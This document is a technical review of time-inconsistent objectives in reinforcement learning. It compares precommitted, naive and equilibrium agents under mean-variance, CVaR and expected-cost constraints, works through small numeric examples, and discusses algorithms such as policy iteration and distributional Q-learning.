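For deterministic policies in a finite mean-variance problem, several equilibria can exist only if some self faces a tie. The choice between a sure 4 and a gamble on 3 or 7 produces two equilibria. In one, the agent enters and takes the 4, which scores 1 from the start. In the other, it leaves, which scores 0.5, because its later self would gamble. A designer can choose the better equilibrium by breaking the tie in favour of the first self, without making the self on heads worse off. Backward policy iteration does not do this, since it keeps whichever tied action it already has. Its result can therefore depend on the starting policy. Lesmana and Pun acknowledge that this may affect performance.

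Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how the selves would settle on one equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and see it as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

### What the agent gives up

Even a unique equilibrium can leave every self worse off than commitment would. Suppose an agent has ten chances to invest 2 now for a return of 3 at the next step, and it counts all future rewards at half their value. Investing is worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 to the self that does it, whatever the others do, so no self invests and every self scores 0. If all ten invested, every self would score at least 2.5.

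This example depends on discounting, but a mean-variance agent can also lose at more than one date. In the coin example, at the start, the equilibrium scores half as much as commitment. After the toss, it scores a quarter as much (0.5 against 2, averaged over heads and tails).

A defender of the equilibrium would answer that the agent cannot commit, by assumption, so the fair comparison is with the naive policy. In both the coin example and the ten-year investment example, the naive policy scores lower than the equilibrium when both are evaluated from the start.

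If a fixed network already commits the agent to its plan, an equilibrium policy lowers the score for no benefit. The case for one is stronger if the system searches for a new plan at each step or its operators will retrain it. Even then, the agent has to predict its later selves correctly, and Lattimore and Hutter note that it must know exactly how its preferences will change. An agent that leaves the coin game because it wrongly expects to take 8, when it would have taken 4, loses half the available score.

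### Long horizons and trading costs

Trading costs can make equilibrium behaviour look odd, because an agent may do better when its later trades cost more. Suppose taking 8 in the coin example carries a fee. With no fee, the agent leaves and scores 0.5. With a fee of 2, it enters and takes a net 6 on heads, which scores 3 − 9/4 = 0.75. With any fee above 4, it takes the 4 instead and scores 1. The first self would pay to have such a fee imposed, even though the fee would never be charged. An investor with a long horizon might likewise buy an asset that is expensive to sell, to stop later selves from trading. Strotz's salary arrangement worked in a similar way. This behaviour makes sense for an agent that expects to change its mind, but an observer who saw only the trades could easily take it for a mistake.

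Long horizons can produce strange results even without fees. In the market used earlier, with c = 1 and 40 years to go, the equilibrium investor holds 0.34 in the risky asset at the start and 0.75 at the end, regardless of wealth. People saving for retirement usually hear the opposite advice, to take less risk as the date approaches. The equilibrium holding rises because early gains and losses accumulate interest, so a bet made 40 years before the end moves final wealth about 2.2 times as much as the same bet made at the end.

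A holding that ignores wealth is harder to justify. Dai and colleagues chose their logarithmic objective because equilibria for other mean-variance objectives can conflict with ordinary investment advice. Their objective is the mean of log wealth minus γ/2 times its variance. With one stock and constant parameters, the equilibrium is to hold a constant share of wealth in the stock, equal to its average return above the riskless rate divided by (1 + γ)σ². In the same market with γ = 2, the investor always keeps half of wealth in the stock. This result doesn't justify the equilibrium for the original objective, because it depends on replacing that objective.

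## The case for choosing an objective that can be planned step by step

Dai and colleagues made the equilibrium investor's choices match ordinary advice by changing what the investor maximises. The fourth response to time inconsistency generalises this approach. If an objective leads an agent and its later selves to disagree about what to do, the designer should replace it with one on which they agree. Little is lost when the original objective was only a proxy for what the designer wanted. People who penalise variance mostly want to avoid bad outcomes, and other objectives also discourage those without making an agent turn down 8 for 4.

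### What breaking independence costs

Some decision theorists go further and argue that a rational agent could not have an objective that violates the independence property. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells an argument Howard Raiffa made in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and a player will draw one at 9:00. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball gives the player a choice between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on the orange prize, and whether the choice the player announces at 8:55 should differ from the one made at 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both obeys independence, because the orange prize is the third lottery mixed into both options.

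Yet when experimenters offer the same prospects as one-off lotteries, the most common choices break the rule. People take the sure million if the orange prize is also $1 million, but gamble on the $5 million if the orange prize is nothing. This pattern is called the Allais paradox.

Peter Hammond turned the argument into a theorem, which he reviews in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). The theorem covers any rule that gives a choice at every point of every finite decision tree and meets two conditions. First, the choice at any point must be the same as if the tree began there. Second, only the consequences on offer and their probabilities may matter, not the order in which choices and chance events occur.

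In the coin example, the first condition requires an agent that prefers a sure 8 to a sure 4 to take 8 on heads. The second requires it to pick 8 even when choosing before the toss, since the possible returns and their probabilities are the same. An agent that prefers 8 to 4 must therefore prefer an even chance of 8 or 0 to an even chance of 4 or 0, as independence requires. If choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent must maximise the expectation of some utility function. Hammond warns that under other objectives, plans may "get revised later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened."

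An agent that violates independence has to give something up, and each of the three agents in the coin example gives up something different. The naive agent abandons its plan. The precommitted agent lets the tails branch affect its choice on heads. The equilibrium agent's choice depends on the order of events. It would pick "enter and take 4" if it could make all its choices at once, but it leaves when it has to choose step by step.

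*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends the precommitted agent's sacrifice. Lotito explains that, on this view, a risk the agent has already run is gone in the sense of having been "borne", but it remains relevant. After the coin lands heads, the agent should still compare an even chance of 4 or 0 with an even chance of 8 or 0, and so take 4. McClennen's resolute agent also takes 4, because McClennen denies that an agent must choose at each point as if the decision tree began there.

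These replies are coherent, and a fixed network already behaves as they recommend. But the designer still has to decide which past risks count. Suppose an agent plays the coin game twice, with a weight of a quarter on variance. If each game is a separate run, the best plan is to take 4 on heads both times. If the two games form a single run, the best plan is to take 8 on heads in the first game, then take the sure 0.5 after a win or 8 on heads again after a loss. For a system that operates continuously, the boundary between runs may be arbitrary, yet it changes what the agent should do.

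Hammond's theorem is also limited to rules that cover every possible decision tree. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* gives conditions under which a decision maker can depart from expected utility, keep to its plans and still ignore what might have happened. A designer who knows an agent's tasks in advance may find that no conflict arises in them, as in the coin game when the weight on variance is below 1/6 or above 3/8, and can then keep the objective.

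### Exponential utility

The exponential utility, (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], is the closest substitute for the mean-variance objective, with λ negative for an agent that dislikes risk. If the return R is normally distributed, this utility equals the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, so λ = −0.5 gives the same variance penalty of a quarter as in the coin example.

The returns in that example are far from normal, and the two objectives rank the plans differently. Under the exponential utility, entering and taking 8 is worth about 1.35, entering and taking 4 about 1.13, and leaving 0.5. After heads, the agent still prefers 8 to 4, so it follows its original plan. Because exp(λR)/λ always rises with R, this agent never gives up reward to make its returns more alike.

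The agent can plan backward with a modified Bellman equation, which Marthe and colleagues give as

Q(s, a) = U(r(s, a)) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(λ max Q(s′, a′)),

where U(r) is the exponential utility of the immediate reward. In the coin example, the values on heads and tails are 8 and 0, so entering is worth −2 log(½e⁻⁴ + ½), or about 1.35. A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can use a version of Q-learning due to Borkar, which averages exp(λQ) over observed outcomes instead of averaging Q. The agent needs no record of past reward, and it makes no difference to its choices whether two coin games count as one run or two.

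Exponential utilities and the expected return are essentially the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly without a record of past reward, by the theorem of Marthe and colleagues described earlier. Tracking the whole distribution of returns does not enlarge this set. The theorem doesn't cover quantiles such as the median, which are not continuous in the required sense, but dynamic programming can't optimise them this way either, because they violate independence.

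Discounting brings the conflict back. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, ten steps from now, the agent will choose between a sure 1.5 and an even chance of 4 or 0. At the start, discounting shrinks these stakes to about a third, which makes the agent less cautious. It values the gamble as much as a sure 1.66 received at that later step, so it plans to gamble. If it applies the same utility afresh when the choice arrives, it values the gamble at only 1.13 and takes the 1.5. Multiplying λ by γ at each step removes the conflict, but the best policy then depends on the time as well as the state.

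A more serious drawback is that the exponential utility puts a ceiling on the value of an uncertain gain. With λ = −0.5, entering the coin game is never worth more than 2 log 2, or about 1.39, however large the prize on heads. If leaving paid 1.4, the agent would leave even if heads paid a million. It would do the same if it already had a million, because its past reward never affects its choices. Moving λ closer to zero raises the ceiling but also makes the agent less cautious about everything else.

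### Applying a risk measure at every step

A designer can also build time consistency into the way risk is calculated. A risk measure summarises an uncertain outcome in one number, and applying one to the whole return usually leads to time inconsistency. A nested, or recursive, measure instead works backward, replacing the uncertain outcome of the last step with a single value, treating that value as certain when evaluating the step before, and so on.

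Cohen and Elliott (2018) prove in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures* that an objective produces time-consistent choices for every set of policies the agent might have if and only if it has the following property. If two plans are identical until some date, and the first is at least as good as the second in every situation that could then arise, the first must also be at least as good when judged earlier. Mean-variance lacks this property because taking 8 is better on heads and no worse on tails, but worse when judged from the start.

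Nesting does not fix every measure. If the designer nests the mean-variance score in the coin example, taking 8 still scores less from the start than taking 4, because a better outcome on heads can lower the score. Scoring by the mean minus the average shortfall below the mean avoids this problem, because that score never falls when an outcome improves. Taking 8 then scores 4 − 2 = 2, taking 4 scores 2 − 1 = 1, and leaving scores 0.5, so taking 8 is the best choice both at the start and after heads.

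The resulting number is hard to interpret in terms of the total return. For example, suppose an agent receives 4 for each head in ten tosses of a fair coin, and the designer measures risk by the average over the worst half of outcomes. This measure is about 15 when applied to the total, but 0 when applied toss by toss, because the worst half of each toss is tails. The nested value thus equals the return in the worst of the 1,024 possible runs.

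The nested measure also depends on when the agent learns the results. If the agent saw all ten tosses at once, the nested measure would give 15 as well, even though the chances of each total would be the same. A designer can use a milder measure at each step, but has to adjust it again whenever the number or length of the steps changes. Exponential utility avoids this problem because applying it step by step gives the same number as applying it to the total.

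Nesting also requires a fixed end date. Under the Basel II banking rules, regulators calculate risk over the next ten days for market losses and over the next year for credit losses, so the end date keeps moving forward. Their measure, value-at-risk, is not recursive, but Cohen and Elliott show that a moving window can lead an investor to revise a plan even when the measure is recursive. Under further conditions on the available policies, they recover a weaker guarantee that the policy the investor ends up following is at least as good, judged today, as the planned one.

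### Utility of a running total

If the agent can track its past reward, the designer can choose almost any utility function f and have the agent maximise E[f(R)]. The square root, for instance, avoids the exponential utility's ceiling and values an even chance of a million or nothing the same as a sure 250,000. It also makes the agent more willing to risk a given amount as its total grows.

For undiscounted tasks, the designer can turn the objective into an ordinary reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in f of its running total. These rewards add up to f(R) minus a constant, so any standard algorithm applies. For discounted tasks, Ávila Pires and colleagues use a running total called the stock, which they update by adding the new reward and dividing by γ to keep past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

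Their distributional method also covers objectives with several running totals. One application is homeostatic regulation, in which an agent tries to keep several quantities near target levels, as an animal does with food and water. Others include conditional value-at-risk and limits on what happens in each run. To test the approach with neural networks, they modified an existing deep Q-learning agent that estimates quantiles of the return, so that it also takes the stock into account and chooses actions by expected utility. The agent learned effectively in small grid worlds and in the Pong experiment described earlier. These tasks are simple, and practical questions about larger ones are left for future work.

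A running total even lets the designer keep the precommitted mean-variance plan without binding the agent to it. In the coin example, as shown earlier, that plan also maximises the expectation of R − (R − 2)²/4. If the designer makes this the agent's objective and keeps the 2 fixed, the later self also prefers 4.

But the target of 2 is the mean return of the best plan in this game. If every payoff rose by 10, the best mean-variance plan would still be to enter and take 4. An agent that still used 2 as its target would leave, because returns of 10 or more are far above it. The designer therefore has to recalculate the target for each new task, which the mean-variance objective did not require.

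### What the substitutes leave out

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study which objectives can be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A reward expresses an objective if both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that when an objective combines the expected returns of several rewards, a single reward can express it only if the objective ranks policies by a weighted sum of those returns.

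The fairness objective scores a policy by the smaller of two people's expected returns, and no ordinary reward can rank policies the same way. Suppose one policy gives the two people expected returns of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. Both policies score 1. Tossing a coin before the run to choose between them gives each person an expected return of 2, so the mixture scores 2. But under an ordinary reward, a mixture of two policies with equal scores always has that same score. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion for maximising one return subject to a minimum on another, and for strict priorities, where a second reward matters only among policies that tie on the first. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a minimum that every policy already meets.

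Hammond derives a similar restriction from a different assumption, that each person's own risks matter but not how they correlate with other people's. Together with the earlier conditions and a few more, this implies that the objective for a group must be an expected sum of individual welfare. A designer who maximises the smaller of two expected returns must reject at least one of these assumptions.

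Skalse and Abate also prove a second theorem, which concerns attitudes to risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no ordinary reward can produce a return equal to the logarithm or the exponential utility of another reward's return. An ordinary reward for an action is the same however much the agent has already accumulated, but under a concave utility the same gain must add less as the total grows.

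Both results depend on a strict standard. If the designer only wants one policy to be optimal, and that policy is stationary and deterministic, some ordinary reward always achieves this. Skalse and Abate set this option aside because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The second theorem also covers runs that may be impossible in a given task. In a task that branches like a tree, such as the coin example, a designer can attach the desired utility to each ending. But this requires detailed knowledge of the task, and the same reward may produce different behaviour elsewhere. Adding a running total to the state is a more general way to avoid the second theorem's limit, but it does not avoid the first's.

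*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of stationary policies each can produce. Applying a nonlinear function f to the return inside the expectation can produce any ranking that scoring whole runs can. The designer can choose rewards and a discount factor that give every run a different return, like a number whose digits record each step, and then let f assign any score to that number. The f in this proof can be extremely irregular, so we can infer little from the result about smooth utilities.

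Functions applied outside the expectation can express objectives that functions inside it can't. For example, an objective might give full marks to any policy that reaches a goal with probability at least one half, and none to the rest. Subramani and colleagues prove that no scoring of individual runs can reproduce this ranking. If reaching the goal raises the average score, reaching it more often raises the score further, but this objective gives every policy above one half the same marks. With enough separate rewards, a function of their expected returns can express every ranking that a scoring of runs can, and more. It may need one reward for each combination of state, action and next state, or 400 rewards for a task with ten states and four actions.

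Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. They also leave open whether objectives that break the axioms of expected utility are reasonable. Some of these objectives have practical uses. For example, a fleet operator's contract might limit average energy use over the year. That limit applies to an expectation, and no method of scoring single days can express it exactly. If the operator instead limited each day's energy use and included the remaining budget in the state, the controller could plan step by step, but the daily limit would forbid busy days that the contract allows.

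## Which solution do standard learning algorithms reach?

A designer who keeps a nonlinear objective may run a familiar algorithm on it without deciding how to handle time inconsistency. How the agent handles the inconsistency then depends on where the algorithm applies the objective. Some algorithms apply it only at the start of the run, some at every state during training, and some each time the agent acts.

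Gradient ascent on the score computed from the start of the episode optimizes for the precommitted policy. Suppose a learner in the coin example initially enters half the time and, on heads, takes 8 half the time. The score rises as the learner takes 8 less often, so the probability of taking 8 falls to zero. Entering then becomes worthwhile, and the learner ends up entering and taking 4. With worse initial probabilities, it can stop at a local optimum, as mean-variance learners often do.

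Policy iteration searches for an equilibrium. In each round it evaluates the current policy, then switches every state to the action that scores best from there, assuming later actions stay the same. Suppose it starts from "enter, take 4". After heads, taking 8 scores higher than taking 4, and at the start, entering still scores higher than leaving under the old policy, so the first round produces "enter, take 8". In the second round entering is worth 0, so the agent switches to leaving, and the third round changes nothing. Judged from the start, the score goes from 1 to 0 to 0.5. Lesmana and Pun's purpose-built method updates heads first, which skips "enter, take 8", but it reaches the same final policy.

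The first round lowers the score, which cannot happen with an ordinary reward. The final policy is still worse than the initial one. If the designer saved whichever version had the best score from the start, the saved version would be "enter, take 4", and the later rounds would not have improved on it.

In a task with a last step, policy iteration always converges unless some self faces a tie between actions. Nothing follows the last decision, so its action is final after one round. The decision before it is final after two rounds, and so on back to the start. Once the policy stops changing, it is an equilibrium.

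Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action and passes the best number back to the previous step. If that number is the mean-variance score, it is 8 on heads and 0 on tails, so entering appears to score 4. This average omits the variance between the two branches, which would lower the score by 4. The learner therefore enters and takes 8. An agent that plans before each action enters intending to take 4, but then recalculates and also takes 8.

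| Method | Result in the coin example | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the score from the start | Enters, takes 4 | 1 |
| Policy iteration | Leaves | 0.5 |
| Q-learning on mean-variance scores | Enters, takes 8 | 0 |
| Planning before each action | Enters, takes 8 | 0 |

### Policy iteration that never settles

Without a last step, policy iteration may cycle. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two states. In one state, the agent incurs a cost of 2 at every step. It chooses a probability a of moving to the other state, where the cost is zero, and this choice adds a cost of 4a. A cost k steps away has weight ½ · 0.99ᵏ + ½ · 0.01ᵏ, so a cost at the next step counts half as much as a cost now, but after that the weight falls by only about 1% a step.

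Each self would prefer the next one to leave. If the next self is sure to leave, its penalty of 6 counts as 3 today, so the present self waits, because waiting has a total penalty of 2 + 3 = 5 and leaving now has a penalty of 6. If no later self will ever leave, the future penalties add up to about 99, so the present self leaves. Policy iteration switches all the selves at once, so it alternates between a policy where they all leave and one where they all wait.

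Cao and Wang add an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, which makes each self randomise a little. They show that the problem then has exactly one equilibrium, in which a self leaves with an average probability of about 0.49. Let x be the value, judged now, of everything from the next step on if the agent is still in the costly state. At the equilibrium, x is about −3.998. Starting from a guess of 0, policy iteration moves x to −81.7 and then to −3.04, after which x alternates between about −50.7 and −3.04. Starting closer would not help, because near the equilibrium each round reverses the error's sign and makes it more than ten times larger.

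A learner with a low enough learning rate could avoid the cycle here. If it moves x only a twentieth of the way to its new value in each round, x goes from 0 to −4.09, −4.04 and −4.00, and then settles at the equilibrium. The cycle therefore comes from changing all the selves' behaviour at once.

Cao and Wang also prove that policy iteration converges exponentially fast when discounting is strong enough. They illustrate this with a six-state problem, where the discount weights are ½ · 0.85ᵏ + ½ · 0.10ᵏ and the change from one round to the next shrinks steadily. But the entropy bonus in that problem has a weight of 2.5, and the theorem requires stronger discounting when the bonus is smaller. If we use the same discounting in the two-state problem and keep the bonus weight at 0.01, policy iteration still cycles, now between about −5.7 and −2.9. If we then replace 0.85 with 0.7, staying is better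 whatever later selves do, and policy iteration converges.

Raising the bonus until the algorithm converges also moves the result away from an equilibrium of the original problem. Cao and Wang's bound on what a self could gain by deviating has one term for the failure to converge and another for the shift caused by the bonus. They contrast their cycle with the convergence result of Huang and colleagues, which covers continuous-time tasks with a fixed end.

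The inconsistency in Cao and Wang's model comes from rewards whose weight depends on when the agent judges them. The model has no nonlinear function of an expectation, so neither the theorem nor the counterexample applies directly to mean-variance objectives. But the mechanism carries over to them. Suppose an agent can quit with nothing or play for a sure reward of 8. After each play, the run ends with probability one half; otherwise the agent faces the same choice again. Rewards are not discounted, and the weight on variance is a quarter, as in the coin example.

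If later selves will quit, playing gives a certain return of 8, so the present self plays. If later selves will always play, the return from playing has a mean of 16 and a variance of 128, which scores −16, so the present self quits. Policy iteration over stationary policies therefore alternates between always quitting and always playing. This problem has no stationary equilibrium, even a randomised one, because randomising between the two actions adds variance. An agent that counts steps has an equilibrium in which it quits at every fourth step and plays at the others.

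### Passing back the right value

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same number to choose the later action and to calculate what that action is worth at the earlier step. When the earlier and later selves disagree, these two uses require different numbers. The backward recursion for mean-variance handles this by storing the expected return alongside the score.

Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022), in *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, studied the problem for non-exponential discounting in tasks without a last step. They judged ordinary policy iteration by whether it reaches an equilibrium, and found both merits and shortcomings. They proposed backward Q-learning, which learns from experience and aims at an equilibrium policy, and compared it with other approximate forms of policy iteration in two gridworlds. Its updates are designed for discounting, so a mean-variance learner would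 need different ones, but it would also have to separate the later self's choice from the earlier self's valuation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where all three kinds of agent get different scores. The agent gives full weight to the current reward and a weight of 0.5 · 0.8ᵏ to a reward k steps ahead. In state 1, it can either move to state 2 for no reward, or take a reward of 2 and move with probability 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 17 and returns the agent to state 1.

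From state 1, always moving scores 18.88. Taking the 2 once and always moving afterwards scores 19.00, so each self does better by taking it if all later selves move. If every self takes it, as naive selves do, the score falls below 17, and moving becomes the better choice. Policy iteration therefore alternates between always moving and always taking the 2. The equilibrium is to choose each action half the time, which scores 18.00.

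At that equilibrium, both actions have the same value to the self that is choosing, so a learner that follows the difference between their values stops. The score measured from the start would still rise if the agent moved more often, so a learner that followed that score's gradient would continue until it always moved. With an ordinary reward, both learners would go in the same direction, and actor-critic methods rely on this. Eshwar and colleagues prove that the directions differ under their discounting.

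The coin example has the same split. If an agent enters and, on heads, takes 8 with probability q, following the gradient of the score from the start lowers q. A critic that scores actions from heads gives 8 a higher value than 4, so training with it raises q. Whether an actor-critic method moves toward the precommitted plan or an equilibrium therefore depends on what its critic estimates, even though the method takes small steps in both cases.

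Eshwar and colleagues deliberately use the local comparison. Their algorithm adjusts the policy quickly and its value estimates slowly. They prove that if the algorithm converges, the result is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it converges.

A form of Q-learning can also reach the precommitted plan under this kind of discounting. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) shows that the best plan, as judged from the start, uses a special rule for the first step and the ordinary exponential-discounting policy afterwards. The algorithm learns a separate table of values for each part. In the two-state example, the agent takes the 2 at the first step and always moves afterwards, scoring 19.00. An agent that used only the first-step table, at every step, would take the 2 each time and score below 17. The method depends on later rewards keeping the same relative weights after the first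 step, and a mean-variance objective has no equivalent property.

### Learners that act on the worst outcomes

Many risk-averse learners aim to improve conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of runs. Distributional reinforcement learning suits this goal because it estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. In 2018, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that in each state the agent pick the action with the best CVaR. Such an agent applies the same fraction at every step to the returns still to come.

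*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) uses small decision problems to prove that this rule need not optimise either of the two usual targets. These are the CVaR of the total return, judged from the start, and nested CVaR, which applies CVaR step by step.

Suppose the designer cares about the average return over the worst 40% of runs. An agent can take a sure 0.1 or toss a fair coin up to twice, receiving 1 at the first success and 0 if both tosses fail. Both tosses fail a quarter of the time, so the worst 40% of runs average 0.375. The learner tosses, which is the best choice when the criterion applies to the total return. Under nested CVaR, tossing has a value of 0, because after one failure the worst 40% of outcomes are all zero, so the sure 0.1 is better.

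Now suppose the agent must make the first toss and can take the sure 0.1 only if that toss fails. At that point, the worst 40% of outcomes from a second toss average 0, so the learner takes the 0.1. Judged from the start, this policy scores 0.1, while tossing again would score 0.375. The rule fails to find the nested optimum in the first problem and the plan that is best from the start in the second.

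The rule reaches the equilibrium in both problems. At the last decision, the learner picks the action that looks best from there. It passes back the whole distribution of returns under that action, so the previous step correctly allows for what the later self will do. Adding a known past reward to every outcome doesn't change which action has the best CVaR, so each self can ignore the past. So in any task with a last step, no self can gain by deviating, provided the distributions are accurate and there are no ties. Without a last step, the rule can cycle as policy iteration does.

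Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example where the objective is the average return over the worst 10% of runs. Going right from the first state gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The best plan from the start is to go right and gamble, because the worst 10% of runs then average 0.7. But at the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all −2, so an agent that applies the same objective afresh there takes the sure 0.

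In this example, a naive agent and an equilibrium agent both go right at the first choice, because the alternative is a loss of 4. They would choose differently if the alternative were a sure gain of 0.5. The naive agent, which plans afresh at each step, would go right, expecting 0.7, and then take the 0. A trained distributional learner would take the 0.5, as the equilibrium agent would, because its estimate for going right would already include that 0.

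Gagne and Dayan also compare three agents in a gridworld, using the worst 18% of outcomes. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Moves sometimes slip downward, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. The precommitted agent heads for the goal on the right from every position. The nested agent goes left at once. The agent that reapplies the same 18% at every state starts towards the goal, but turns back if it slips to a lower row. Its behaviour therefore differs from both the precommitted and the nested solutions.

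The equilibrium a learner reaches can be very poor when judged from the start. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses twice between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The designer cares about the average result in the worst 10% of runs. By that measure the sure loss looks better at the second choice, and given that the agent will take it there, it looks better at the first choice too. The learner therefore loses 10 in total, whereas gambling both times would give an average gain of 79 in the worst 10% of runs. (The paper's table has 7.9, an arithmetic slip.) The updates settle at the equilibrium after two rounds, although the paper presents this as a failure to converge.

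Trajectory Q-Learning instead scores an action by the return of the whole run, given the states visited and actions taken so far. At the second choice, the agent still considers both possible outcomes of the first gamble, so it gambles again. This works because state transitions are deterministic and the recorded history excludes rewards. If the agent knew the outcome of the first gamble, the earlier reward would be a constant, and the agent would go back to taking the sure loss.

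### Recovering the plan from the start

A precommitted CVaR agent can also carry out its plan by changing the fraction of worst outcomes it considers as it goes. In Gagne and Dayan's two-choice example, a tenth of runs reach the second choice, and these are the worst tenth. Once there, the agent should therefore consider all the outcomes instead of the worst 10%. The gamble's mean is 0.7, so the agent gambles, as planned.

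In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this idea into a dynamic programming method that adds the current fraction to the state. The method was supposed to produce one policy that works for every starting fraction. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found a problem in which it returns a suboptimal policy, and Godbout and Durand explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). The designer in that problem cares about the worst half of runs, and half of all runs reach a state with three actions. The method's policy takes the second action there if the current fraction is at most 0.5, and the first action otherwise.

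The method calculates as if the fraction stayed at 0.5, so its calculation uses the second action. But if the agent takes that action, the runs through this state make up the entire worst half, and the correct fraction is 1. At a fraction of 1, the same policy would take the first action. The recursion therefore never evaluates the second action at the fraction that applies to it, so it overestimates the policy's score. The best choice is the third action.

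Even with a better algorithm, one policy would not work for all starting fractions. In the same problem, Godbout and Durand show that starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a fraction of 0.5 at this state, yet each requires a different action. Their proof concerns deterministic policies, and they recommend training a separate policy for each starting fraction. The result also casts doubt on whether the precommitted policy in Gagne and Dayan's gridworld is the best plan, because they calculated it with equations based on Chow's method, which doesn't guarantee that.

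Policy-gradient methods avoid the recursion by improving the CVaR of the total return directly. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) studies one such method. Most of these methods search over policies that depend only on the current state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that such policies can perform worse than the best policy, which may depend on past reward.

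Other learners keep track of past reward. In Lim and Malik's method, the agent starts with a threshold equal to the return that separates the worst runs from the rest. It lowers this threshold as rewards arrive. An agent that follows this rule and has the correct return distributions carries out the best plan, provided that plan is unique and depends only on the current state. Lim and Malik leave open whether learning always finds those distributions.

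*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) covers weighted averages of CVaRs at several fractions. Its algorithm uses the distribution of returns from the start of an episode to build a utility function, learns the best policy for that function with past reward included in the state, then repeats both steps. Moghimi and Ku prove that a lower bound on the policy's score never falls from one repetition to the next, but not that the algorithm finds the best policy for the weighted average.

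## Constraints that hold only on average

A limit on expected cost lets an agent incur more cost in one branch of a task if it incurs less in another. Suppose a fair coin leads to state A or state B, and the agent can incur up to one unit of cost in either. One unit yields a reward of 10 in A and 4 in B, and expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best plan from the start is to incur one unit in A and none in B, which gives an expected reward of 5 at an expected cost of 0.5.

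An agent that reapplies the same limit on arrival can incur a cost of 0.5 in either A or B. It gets a reward of 5 in A or 2 in B, so its expected reward is 3.5, although its expected cost is still 0.5. It loses 1.5 in expected reward because it incurs a cost of 0.5 in B, where the same cost yields less reward than in A.

In both A and B, the agent would want to change the original plan. In A, the plan uses twice what the limit allows when reapplied there, and in B it leaves an allowance unused. The agent has no decision to make before the coin lands, so foresight doesn't help, and the naive and equilibrium agents behave alike.

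### Carrying the remaining budget forward

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example of this conflict that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. A process runs forever and may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in certain bad states. A fair coin sends it either to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 per step and rarely leads to bad states. Action b earns $20 per step and leads to them 10% of the time.

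Judged from the start, b breaks the 12.5% limit because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%, so the plan is to take a. But once the process has reached y, an agent that applies the limit afresh takes b, because 10% is below the limit.

Here replanning causes the agent to break the limit, whereas in the budget example it only wasted reward. An agent that meets a limit in every branch also meets it on average, but in Haviv's example no action can bring the first region below 20%.

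Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan remains optimal at y if the agent adjusts the limit. Half the time, the process enters the other region, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. To keep the average within 12.5%, it can spend at most 5% of its time in bad states after reaching y. With a limit of 5%, the agent at y also takes a. In the budget example, the adjusted limits are 1 in A and 0 in B.

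The agent cannot work out these limits from its past spending. In the budget example, it has spent nothing when it arrives, and its limit depends on what it would have spent in the other state. For tasks of fixed length, Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe a recursion that finds the limits together with the plan. Let V(s, r) be the best expected reward from state s when expected cost from then on may not exceed r. At each step, the agent chooses an action and sets a limit for every possible next state. The immediate cost plus the average of those limits must not exceed r.

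In the budget example, V(A, r) = 10r and V(B, r) = 4r for r up to 1, so an agent that starts with r = 0.5 assigns the whole allowance to A. Because r is now part of the state, the agent still prefers this plan at later steps. However, the problem is larger, and the agent has to weigh every possible next state against the others before it knows which will occur.

Chong and colleagues suspect that this repair would not satisfy Haviv, because the limit at y still depends on a region the process can no longer enter. They sharpen the objection with a lottery example. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If she loses the lottery, she will be broke 20% of the time if she lives modestly and 40% of the time if she buys a yacht. If she wins, she can save the money or squander it, and squandering is more enjoyable.

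If the chance of winning is 1%, the best plan is to live modestly after losing and squander everything after winning. The winner can be reckless only because winning is so unlikely. Even if squandering left the winner broke all the time, the average time spent broke would be 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 100% = 20.8%.

### Putting a price on cost

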